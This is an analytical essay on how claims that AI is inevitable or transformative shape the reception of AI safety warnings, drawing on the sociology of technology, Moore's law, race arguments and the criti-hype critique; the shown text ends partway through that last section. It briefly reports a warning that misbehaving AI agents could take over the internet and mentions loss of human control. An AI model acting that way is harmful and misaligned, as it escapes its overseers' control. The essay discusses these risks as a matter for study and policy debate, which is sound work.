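# Claims that a technology is inevitable, and how they affect the reception of AI safety concerns

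## What is claimed when a technology is called inevitable

An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology will arrive, or will arrive in a given form or by a given time, whatever people decide. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), politicians and some of the industry's critics make such claims about AI. They often come with a transformation claim, which is a statement that AI will change society profoundly, for good or ill. AI safety concerns are warnings that advanced AI may cause severe harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The question is whether claims of inevitability and transformation affect the reception of these warnings, meaning whether people notice them, believe them, act on them, fund the work they call for, or dismiss them.

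In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed the call. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities out of public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A few days later Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said there cannot be a moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China. Qi (2026) relayed his remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese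 state-run Global Times.

In these replies, Musk and Johnson both disputed that slowing down was an available response to the danger, but neither disputed the danger itself. Musk predicted what researchers will do, while Johnson pointed to a rival who would carry on.

### Arrival, date, form, effects, rivals

In its simplest form, the claim is only that the technology will arrive. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the first printed assertion that a technological "singularity" is inevitable to a 1983 piece by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. The term means a point past which technical change runs away from human affairs as we know them. Vinge wrote that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". People who warn about AI make similar claims. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite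 of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the same essay warned of civilization-level damage unless someone intervenes, so he called the passage inevitable but left open whether that damage would occur.

A claim about the date is stronger. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, puts the singularity in the mid-2040s and calls it our "destiny". But many people give dates without claiming that the dates are fixed. Late in 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that "Superintelligence is arriving". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in the same post he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, and spoke of a "default path" that companies could leave. His statement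 is a forecast of what happens if nobody changes course. It becomes an inevitability claim only if one adds that nobody can change course, as audiences may well do.

A claim of inevitability can also cover the form a technology takes. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke in autumn 2026 of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence" and immediately added that "the choices we make now matter", according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. He took the arrival as given but treated the kind of machine as open. Someone who considered the form fixed as well would say that AI has to come the way it is coming now, as very large systems from a handful of companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close reading of essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, interprets both writers as turning the decisions of particular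 firms and investors into a historical logic that no one chose. The essays don't always fit this interpretation. Altman writes that the path to the "Intelligence Age" is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", which suggests that the process depends partly on what people decide.

Karpf (2026) rejects all of these claims in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that regulation shapes market incentives, and so affects which uses of a technology are profitable. This is a good reason to think that the form a technology takes is not inevitable, and probably not its pace either, but it is a weaker reason to think that anyone could keep the technology from arriving at all.

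A person can also claim that a technology's effects are fixed once it exists. Amodei (2026) rejects this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train and test their systems and on what governments require of them, though people imagine that building AI is like rolling cosmic dice with a set probability of disaster. So a person can believe that AI is unstoppable and still think its consequences are not yet settled.

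The last version is conditional. The race argument, which Johnson made, holds that restraint is futile because a rival would build the technology anyway. Amodei likewise writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* quotes the journalist Tim Higgins, who described Anthropic's position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Anthropic falls behind OpenAI if it slows alone, and the United States probably falls behind China if every American company slows. The argument doesn't rule out a slowdown that the rivals join and that each can verify. It can also be used to limit restraint rather than reject it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*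 reports Amodei's condition that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. An unconditional claim of inevitability leaves no such room for diplomacy, so it matters which of the two claims a speaker has made.

People with very different views of AI make these claims. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds the idea of a predetermined future in the writing of people who fear extinction, accelerationists who want AI as fast as possible, and some scholars critical of the industry. The first group argues for centralised control and the accelerationists argue against any regulation, while the critics suspect that reform is pointless. Since all three groups start from the same premise, it probably implies little about policy without other beliefs.

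### Transformative is a different claim

Fisher and Severini divide the debate over whether AI will transform society into two camps. "Transformationalists" argue that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society, and "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak variant, depending on how certain its members are.

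Kurzweil is the prime example of a strong transformationalist. He grants that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, in an S-curve. But he argues that each technology builds on the last and each new curve climbs more steeply, so together they produce steady exponential growth. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns and traces it back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini place Altman in the same group, along with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The weak variant is probabilistic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that the radical transformation of humanity depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving technically feasible, both of which he thinks are likely but not guaranteed.

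Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute that growth will stay exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster, holds that anything under competitive pressure runs into natural limits, so what looks exponential is the middle of an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Strong skeptics think nobody can make useful long-range predictions. The economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead, and the philosopher John Searle argued that the idea of building a non-biological intelligence is confused.

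In the definition of a transformationalist, "inevitably" describes the effect of continued AI development, and whether development must continue is a separate question. Someone could believe that AI will certainly remake society if people keep building it, and also that people can stop. Wang's post comes close to this view, and Bostrom's first condition leaves room for it, since a deliberate halt is one way for a trend to end. Someone could also believe that a technology might spread whatever anyone does and not matter very much. Fisher and Severini move from the claim about effects to the claim about development in their conclusion, where they describe believers in transformation as people who "believe that AGI is inevitable" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks). This is a natural move, and listeners presumably make it as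 well.

### Three things a cautious person might ask for

People who warn about AI ask for different things. Some want a slowdown, which is a deliberate reduction in the pace of development, or a pause, which stops development for a set time or for particular systems. Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that he wants legislation that "pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Others want rules on how AI is used. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, records that an IBM executive at a 2023 Senate hearing asked for rules on specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself". Others want technical safety work, such as better ways to train models to behave, look inside them, and block their misuse.

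The claim that a technology will arrive is a strong argument against trying to slow or stop it, but hardly an argument against other safety measures. A ban improves safety by keeping a system from existing, so if the system will exist regardless, the ban has drawbacks and no benefit. A rule on how a hospital or a police force may use AI already assumes that AI will exist. The case for technical safety work, if anything, gets stronger, because methods for controlling a machine are more valuable the surer we are that somebody will build it. Musk followed this reasoning in his reply to Amodei, giving up on slowing research but keeping the option of withholding its products.

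The protection isn't complete. If the date is fixed and near, safety researchers have less time, and their work may look hopeless too. The race argument also applies to rules on use when compliance costs money that foreign competitors don't have to spend. And someone who thinks the form of AI is fixed has little reason to fund attempts to design it differently.

The claim that a technology will eventually arrive is a weaker objection to a slowdown than it sounds, because a slowdown is meant to delay the technology, not prevent it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants to slow it down. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making models safer. Anyone who calls his proposal futile has to claim that it wouldn't delay the technology, which is a much stronger claim than that the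 technology will eventually arrive.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the two claims pull on the case for restraint. Suppose a listener values restraint like this:

value of restraint = chance of harm × loss if it happens × share of the risk that restraint removes − cost of restraint

The figures below are an illustration in arbitrary units. Nobody has estimated them.

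| What the listener believes | Chance | Loss | Share removed | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1,000 | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| AI is coming anyway | 10% | 1,000 | 3% | 10 | −7 |
| It is coming anyway, and the harm would be ten times worse | 10% | 10,000 | 3% | 10 | 20 |
| The same, and restraint forgoes vast benefits | 10% | 10,000 | 3% | 100 | −70 |

The inevitability claim lowers the share, which turns a worthwhile precaution into a waste even though the danger is as large as before. A transformation claim that enlarges only the loss restores the precaution's original value, so a listener could believe AI is unstoppable and still favour restraint for the sake of the 3 per cent. But transformation claims usually enlarge the benefits of AI as well. Amodei's September essay opens with the prospect of curing most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone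 who believes that will see each year of delay as a serious harm.

If the share of risk that restraint removes returns to 30 per cent, while the loss and the cost stay at their larger values, the result is 200. This is ten times the starting figure, just as −70 is ten times −7. A transformation claim that raises the stakes equally on both sides therefore magnifies the verdict the listener had already reached. That verdict depends on whether restraint removes more or less than a tenth of the risk, so people's beliefs about whether AI can be stopped may matter more than how momentous they think it will be. Real listeners may reason quite differently, and evidence is needed to establish how they respond.

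### Four routes from claim to reception

Each term in the formula suggests a way for claims of inevitability to change how people receive a warning. The simplest is futility, where the listener accepts that the danger is real but loses interest in restraint after concluding that it would remove almost none of the danger.

A claim of inevitability can lead listeners to do nothing because action seems futile, but it can also make them hurry. A listener who believes that someone will certainly build AGI has a reason to build it first, since holding back now means handing the prize to a rival. Restraint becomes less attractive, and harm may become more likely because everybody hurries. By 1993 Vinge had named competition for advantage as one of the forces that would bring about superintelligence. In Quartz's reading of Amodei's January essay, the prize is so great that nobody inside the race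 can be trusted to slow it. Fisher and Severini go further, suggesting that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

Discredit lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of harm. Warnings about AI tend to include very large claims about its power, and someone who takes those claims as hype, meaning expectations beyond what the evidence at the time supports, may dismiss the warning too. Amodei complains that Anthropic's efforts to inform the public about the risks get it "accused of hype". The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele took Amodei's call for a slowdown as the pitch of a firm preparing to sell shares: "buy the safety premium". Critics make a related charge, criti-hype, against criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology's power and turns them into warnings. In the illustration, a listener who cuts the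 chance of harm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and keeps the other starting values arrives at −7, the same figure as under futility, so the two kinds of dismissal could look identical to an observer.

Amplification can have the opposite effect, because people may take calls for caution more seriously when the stakes are higher. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that likened the danger from AI to that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps toward global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. More recently, over 70 British members of parliament and peers asked their prime minister to back a ban on developing superintelligence. *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, a 2026 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, argues that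 politicians become more willing to restrict AI, despite the economic cost, once they see it as a security matter. These episodes suggest that higher stakes can help the case for caution, but eminent scientists had signed the 2023 statement, and Guterres stressed that the loudest alarms came from AI's own developers. It is hard to tell whether he was responding to the size of the danger or to the standing of the people who described it.

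## Theories of how expectations shape technologies and the standing of critics

Sociologists and historians of technology have long suspected that the belief that restraint is useless is partly self-fulfilling. If enough engineers, investors and ministers treat a technology as certain, they train the people, build the factories and write the budgets that bring it about. Critics who question whether to build it then find that everyone else is discussing how. Other scholars reply that some technologies succeed regardless of what people say about them. The two views have different implications for anyone who urges caution.

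### Four kinds of determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Scholars have rejected it many times, but it still thrives. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt, who studies digital technology in society, distinguished four kinds of technological determinism.

Justificatory determinism is the practice of defending a decision by claiming that technology requires it. Managers use it when they tell staff that automation leaves no alternative to redundancies, and ministers use it when they say the digital age requires a policy. A worker who objects to the redundancies then seems to be opposing progress rather than her manager's decision.

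Descriptive determinism is the view that technical change has historically come from outside society and then altered it. Historians can check this view against cases, and many have found it inadequate because they repeatedly found that customers, patrons and regulators had shaped the technology.

Methodological determinism is the rule that researchers should start with the technologies available to a society or an organisation and work outwards. Wyatt suspects that most of her colleagues follow it, since a scholar who thought technology made no difference would have nothing to study.

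Normative determinism is the worry that technology has grown too large and complicated for politics to control, and that people now judge it only by efficiency.

A counterexample can refute descriptive determinism, but it does little to stop a manager from using a claim of inevitability to win over staff, who need to believe it only briefly. Normative determinism also poses a problem for people who are cautious about AI, because many of them hold it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds it in warnings by Senator Sanders and others, which present AI as at some level out of control. On this view, people can only adapt their own behaviour and put up "guardrails", and the more ambitious idea of designing AI for humane purposes from the start drops out of the discussion.

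Technological determinists also differ in their politics. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin (2016) likewise identify four types, which they sort on two scales, one of them running from maintaining social order to changing society radically.

Dotson (2015) focuses more on how people come to think this way. He treats determinism as a governing mentality, a habit of adapting to technologies rather than deciding about them, and connects it with "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley doctrine that inventors should try things without asking first. He argues that the constraints of ordinary life help form this habit, which seems plausible because someone who has never had a say over a technology has little reason to expect one. People who think this way don't debate a critic's objections at all.

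### Momentum, and the dilemma of control

Thomas Hughes, the American historian of electric power, thought that technological determinists were right about mature systems and their critics were right about young ones. The builders of a young system have to bargain with customers, bankers and governments, and the system reflects those bargains. As it grows, it acquires trained people, special-purpose machines, large physical structures, and organisations whose survival depends on the system continuing. Hughes called this technological momentum. By the time a system is mature, its influence on society is greater than the reverse.

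Hughes's best case, from a 1969 article, is the German chemical firm BASF. Before the First World War its engineers learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and during the war the state needed ammonia for explosives. After the war, the firm had expensive plant and engineers who knew high-pressure chemistry better than anyone but had too little to do. They turned to making methanol, and then petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol uneconomic, but by then the firm, now part of the combine IG Farben, had invested heavily in it. In December 1933 it signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price. Hughes claimed that the machinery made the deal attractive to men who might otherwise have had no particular reason to want it, not that it compelled them to sign.

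Hughes's theory of technological momentum implies that objections to a technology are easier to address early than late. He thought momentum could break, but usually only after a shock from outside, such as the 1970s oil crisis for American makers of large cars.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Opponents can call critics' early warnings speculative for lack of evidence, and by the time critics have the evidence, the technology is in wide use. In between there may be a period when some evidence exists and some control remains. Inevitability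 claims do harm in this period because anyone who accepts them believes that control is already gone.

Collingridge thought that most of a technology's social effects could not be forecast, so he wanted decisions that people could reverse rather than better forecasting. This meant choosing designs whose failures do little damage, keeping alternatives in working order, and having someone watch for errors. He also argued that competition is one of the things that make technologies inflexible, with the multiple-warhead missile as his example. A race is therefore one way people lose control of a technology, which is a reason to try to ease the race early.

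His advice works quite well for many of the ordinary harms of AI. It helps much less with the gravest warnings, because the feared mistake may be impossible to correct.

### From promise to requirement

Hughes and Collingridge say little about the period before there are facilities or equipment to protect, when a technology consists mostly of talk. The sociology of expectations studies how this talk about a technology's future influences money, work and rules in the present. The talk includes formal forecasts, but *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, a review of the field, stresses how many expectations arise and circulate informally.

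The field's central mechanism comes from the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, claimed that promises "are converted into requirements", and he returned to the idea in *Forceful Futures* (2000). With his colleague Arie Rip he also applied it to membranes, thin filters that separate one substance from another. Dutch researchers had worked on various filters for various purposes before people began to speak of "membrane technology" as a single thing with a future. The conversion goes roughly like this:

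1. Somebody promises that a technique could solve a problem. The more urgent the problem and the better the speaker's record, the more attractive the promise.
2. Others accept it and repeat it, and it goes onto the agendas of ministries, firms and research councils.
3. People fill in the vague picture. The technique must reach a certain price or purity by a certain year, and laboratories can see what they should work on.
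4. Funders create a protected space, in which researchers have money and time and don't yet have to show a profit.
5. The researchers now have to deliver what they said was possible. Outsiders come under pressure as well: a director whose competitors are all investing in membranes has to explain to shareholders why his firm isn't.
6. Partial results support new promises, and the cycle begins again.

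Between the first step and the fifth, the burden of giving reasons shifts from promoters, who had to justify trying the technique, to doubters, who have to justify staying out. This can happen even if no one has answered their doubts. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe this shift in terms of a horizon of expectation on which the new technology appears necessary, or at least highly desirable.

Van Lente's example at the level of a whole culture was the worldwide race for high-definition television, which no country wanted to be without. Japan and Europe spent years on largely analogue systems that digital television then displaced. Sharper television did come, as expected, but much of the money had gone into systems based on a wrong expectation about its form.

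A promise about a technology can also remain credible after the technology fails. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that people blame such failures on a shortage of resources: too little money, too much legislation, or a society that wasn't ready. Few people examine the credibility of whoever made the promise. Critics and regulators can therefore get the blame for a failure they predicted.

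Promises about a technology don't always lead firms to develop it. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* describes two branches of nanotechnology in which open-ended promises strongly influenced policy discussions, but firms held back because nobody could say what customers would eventually want. Policymakers may thus treat a technology as certain while the people who would have to build it are waiting for one another to act.

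For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. They reported that hype could harm their research by raising hopes and fears they couldn't meet, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Researchers can evidently help turn a promise into an obligation while privately doubting it, so the cycle can run without sincere believers at every step. But 25 interviews in one country can't establish how common this is.

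The same mechanism can put a danger on the agenda as surely as a benefit. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. If ministers accept that advanced AI might escape human control, a company with no safety team may have to explain why it lacks one, much as a firm without a membrane programme once did. Van Lente's theory applies to whoever sets the shared agenda first, and in principle that could be the people urging caution.

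### Prophecies that fulfil themselves, and Moore's law

In 1948, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a general way that expectations can shape events, the self-fulfilling prophecy. It starts as a false account of a situation and leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is failing, they all withdraw their savings, and the bank fails.

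Merton's 1936 essay describes the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that provokes the behaviour that defeats it. Marx had forecast that wealth would concentrate and misery deepen, and Merton thought that the forecast itself had helped workers to organise and so slowed the process. People who warn of a disaster hope to prevent it in the same way, but if they succeed, their warning looks like a false alarm, whereas promoters get credit for foresight when their predictions fulfil themselves.

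The standard technological example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue, at least in the short term, which would take the count from about 60 to about 65,000 by 1975. That year he changed the period to two years, as IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse* recounts. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Forty years of doubling every two years gives

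2,300 × 2^20 ≈ 2.4 billion

and one of Intel's leading server chips of 2011 had about 2.6 billion.

The forecast was this accurate partly because the industry planned by it. A chip factory needs machines that print finer lines, and chemicals, masks and test equipment to match, all from different companies. A supplier who is ready two years before or after the others loses money. In 1992 the American industry association brought engineers from these companies together to write a roadmap, which became an international document at the end of the decade. For each coming generation of chips, it gave a year and the line widths and techniques that manufacturers would need, and it marked in red the items that nobody knew how to make. Each firm could see what it had to have ready and what its competitors would probably have.

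The schedule for Moore's law was van Lente's requirement in the form of a table. A chipmaker that doubted the schedule and planned for a slower pace would fall behind if the others kept to it. Eventually people talked about the trend as something society couldn't do without. *Less than Moore?*, a blog essay that itself calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, describes a BBC programme in which the physicist Michio Kaku appeared in front of scenes of rioting. He called the end of the law perhaps the greatest single economic threat to modern society. Enthusiasts could also use the law to answer complaints, by telling buyers who were disappointed with a computer to wait for the next one.

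But belief alone couldn't have done this. Shrinking transistors improved chips because of a relation that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage fall together, the power per unit of area stays the same, so smaller transistors can run faster without getting hotter. The relation broke down in the mid-2000s. Insulating layers had become only about five atoms thick, current leaked, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. Clock speeds, which had climbed for decades, stalled at three to four gigahertz for years, and no roadmap could get them rising again. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, and the roadmap in its old form ended in 2016.

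*It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) argues that the law cannot really end, because its definition changes as the industry does. If so, the law has little value as a forecast, since it can be adjusted to fit whatever happens. Moore gave a talk titled "No Exponential is Forever", to which he added that "We can Delay Forever".

Moore's law fits Merton's definition only in part. The bank was sound until the rumour began, whereas physics and eager customers supported Moore's forecast from the start. Nobody can rerun the years since 1965 without the roadmap to see how much the belief contributed. *Moore's Curse* argues that the law's success bred unjustified expectations of other technologies, most of which have nothing like Dennard's relation to aid their progress. Fisher and Severini suggest that AGI may become inevitable because powerful competitors believe it is, which would be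 a case of Merton's mechanism. As with Moore's law, belief can attract funding for the attempts, but whether any of them succeeds depends on what is technically possible.

### Who doubts, and what doubting achieves

For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people who designed, managed and criticised the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. He reported that people's doubts about the missiles' accuracy varied with their distance from the production of the accuracy figures. The engineers who produced the figures knew how much judgement went into them and that a test flight across the Pacific was not the same as a wartime flight over the pole. Officers and managers who were committed to the missiles, but had no hand in producing the figures, took them at face value. Doubt was higher again among more distant people, who distrusted the whole establishment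 or preferred a rival weapon such as the bomber. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty at middle distance the certainty trough.

Ministers, investors and senior executives tend to be in the certainty trough, where they hear the makers' conclusions without most of the qualifications. Warnings reach them from insiders, who have the knowledge but also a salary to lose and often a duty of confidentiality, and from outsiders, who can speak freely but are easy to dismiss as ignorant or partisan. A public warning from an insider should therefore carry unusual weight. This may be part of why Guterres emphasized in 2023 that the loudest alarms came from AI's own developers.

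MacKenzie's curve is a sketch and doesn't fit every case, because people who build something can also be too confident in it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, reported in 2005 that some of them were less alert to their models' faults than scientists who worked mainly with observations. In AI, Galanos found that influential figures with no technical specialism had done much to present the field as utopia or as nightmare, while few specialists took part in the public debates. By 2026, as Amodei's essays show, the head of an AI company could be confident about both the cures and the catastrophes. The curve also concerns whether a technology works as its makers claim, but a person who warns about AI may think it is dangerous because it works extremely well.

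Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, argue that sceptics have helped to sustain AI since the 1950s. They call the thinking machine a technological myth, meaning a belief that has spread through a culture, whether or not it is true. The myth includes the ideas that the brain is equivalent to a computer, that a thinking machine is feasible in the near future, and that computers will surpass people in every field. In their account, the myth centres on the open question of whether anyone can build such a machine, and each controversy renews interest in the answer. They draw a comparison with parapsychology, which the sociologist David Hess thought could not exist without controversy. Their recent example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, believed had become sentient. Google dismissed the claim. Ballatore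 and Natale think the dispute revived the myth, though it also started a useful discussion about how easily people overrate such systems.

If Ballatore and Natale are right that both praise and attack keep the myth of AI going, a sceptic who attacks AI's promises helps to promote it. But it is then hard to know what evidence would count against their theory. They also record that major funders cut their spending on AI from 1974 onwards, after disappointing results, so controversy did not protect AI's funding, though it may have kept the idea in circulation.

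### Shared pictures of a good future

In a 2009 article, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary to explain why the United States and South Korea, which both built nuclear reactors, argued about them so differently. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future reached through science and technology. They found that American officials pictured atomic energy as a dangerous force that the state was responsible for containing, while the South Korean government pictured it as a means of national development. The South Korean picture had great appeal in a country that had come through colonial rule, war and poverty.

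The difference mattered to critics. An American who said that a reactor was unsafe was using the regulators' own terms and could expect at least a procedural hearing. A South Korean who said the same could seem to be obstructing the nation's recovery, and organised opposition grew only with the country's democratisation in the late 1980s. People who reject an imaginary may have to explain why they don't want their country to prosper, rather than why they won't support a device, as van Lente's doubters do. Scholars have since looked for imaginaries in national AI strategies.

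This suggests that the same warning about AI could succeed in one country and fail in another, and that it does best where speakers can present safety as part of what people there already want their country to be. The weakness of the idea is that once a government has chosen a policy, a scholar can usually find a picture of the future that appears to explain it.

### The case for a qualified determinism

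Most of these scholars regard determinism as a mistake and study the effects of believing in it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, thought they had rejected too much of it. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he noted that people use the phrase mainly to dismiss someone else's claim, and he outlined a defensible version.

Allan Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. In his account, societies, armies and firms adopt various arrangements of people and machines for local reasons, and some of these make them richer or stronger. Groups without such advantages lose wars or markets, or copy the winners before that happens. Over enough rounds of competition, much the same kinds of arrangement survive, regardless of what the people involved intended or preferred.

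Dafoe also held that much of the disagreement is about scale. A historian who studies a technology closely finds choice everywhere. In a well-known study by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, young racers, women and worried older riders wanted different things from the bicycle in the late nineteenth century, and the design depended on how those disputes were resolved. Historians who look across several centuries and continents instead see industrial states displacing the rest, regardless of what individual users wanted.

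This argument is much better than the manager's because it names a checkable cause. It implies that restraint will fail when the restrained party gives up wealth or power that a rival can then take. But selection pressure is only as strong as the competition, so it is weaker where a technology gives little advantage or, as with the race argument, where rivals can verify a joint slowdown.

The advantage may also be slow to arrive. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use electricity as their model of a general-purpose technology in war. They argue that such technologies favour militaries that can draw on a robust industrial base in the technology, and they think AI will plausibly bring about a similar transformation. If so, a rival that builds a powerful system first gains less than the race argument suggests until its industry has learned to use it, and a short slowdown might do less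 harm than people fear. AI that greatly speeds up its own improvement might not follow this pattern.

Simultaneous invention offers determinists another kind of support. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. They include calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and the telephone, by Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray. Some entries are doubtful, since two devices with the same name could be quite different. But the list makes it hard to believe that the world would have no telephones if Bell had died young.

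Duplication proves less than it seems to, however, and a thought experiment by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price shows why. Let a thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. The share of apples on which exactly k hands land is approximately

P(k) = e^(−1) / k!

so about 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more. Someone who saw only the 632 picked apples would notice that four in ten had been "discovered" more than once, and might conclude that every apple on the tree was bound to go. In fact more than a third of them are still there. With five people to each apple the share left over falls below 1 per cent.

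Ogburn and Thomas's long list of inventions made independently by more than one person shows that individual inventors are replaceable. Whether an invention arrives depends on how many people keep trying, and the inventors on the list had no agreement to stop. Many people are trying out inexpensive ideas in AI, but only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, so the evidence from simultaneous invention applies more to those ideas than to the largest models.

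### When the claim would be true

Taken literally, the claim that people will build a machine whatever people decide contradicts itself. A sensible version has to specify whose decisions would make no difference. "AGI will arrive whatever our company does" can be true while "AGI will arrive whatever all governments do together" is false, and speakers often shift from one claim to the other.

For a single company or country the claim is true if the technology is feasible, if someone else is able and willing to build it, and if the company or country can neither stop them nor talk them out of it. It takes surprisingly little willingness. Suppose that ten developers decide independently, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

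1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

and with a hundred developers it is a near certainty. If instead a single agreement covers all ten, and has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the danger is 10 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how almost everyone could be reluctant and the technology could come anyway, and also why this doesn't settle what a joint decision could do.

A technology is inevitable for people acting collectively only if no agreement they could actually reach to prevent it would hold. This is most likely when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and quickly profitable, and when the knowledge to build it has already spread. It is least likely when building it requires rare equipment that inspectors can count. The largest AI models currently need a great deal of such equipment, but that may change because the cost of reaching a given level of ability tends to fall. A claim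 of inevitability could therefore be false for the first system of some kind but true for later ones.

Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy also applies here, because how likely each developer is to hold back depends partly on what it expects the others to do. A false claim of inevitability about those ten developers could become true within a year because their expectations changed, without any change in the technology.

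### How large the effects are

These theories describe mechanisms but don't estimate how large the effects are. Van Lente offers good reasons to think that an accepted promise makes doubt harder to voice, but they don't show whether a warning loses a tenth of its audience or nine tenths. Case studies are a poor basis for such an estimate, because scholars mostly study technologies that somebody built or at least spent heavily on, and promises that nobody acted on leave little evidence.

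The theories also make conflicting predictions about what would happen if loud claims of inevitability filled the newspapers for a year. Van Lente's work suggests that critics would have to justify their doubts. Ballatore and Natale's account suggests that critics would get plenty of attention, and that this attention would help the technology. Merton's 1936 essay suggests that the claims might provoke opposition, and Dafoe's suggests that they would make little difference where competition is strong. Whatever happened, one of these theories would seem to explain it afterwards. Choosing between them requires comparing cases in which the claims differ but other conditions are as similar as possible.

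These theories also may not apply to AI. They come from studies of membranes, missiles, reactors, power grids and synthetic petrol, where usually one group of people promised the benefits and another warned of the harm. AI companies often do both. When the head of an AI company says its product could be catastrophic, it is unclear from van Lente's theory whether the warning casts doubt on the technology's promise or makes that promise larger.

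## The argument that AI safety warnings are themselves a form of hype

When the head of an AI company warns that its product could be catastrophic, many critics treat the warning as advertising. They call this criti-hype, a term coined in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists, but by 2026 critics were applying the word mainly to the companies' own executives and researchers. The accusation changed from believing companies' boasts too readily to exaggerating the danger of one's own product in order to sell it.

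### The steps of the argument

The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could wipe out humanity assumes that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. AI companies profit when investors, customers and governments believe this.
3. So the warnings work as advertising, whatever the speaker intends.
4. They also draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.
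5. They encourage governments to write rules that suit the largest companies.

People who make this argument rarely agree on all of it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the warnings work as advertising but grants that the risks may also be real. He jokes that a technology that can wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of the people giving the warnings.

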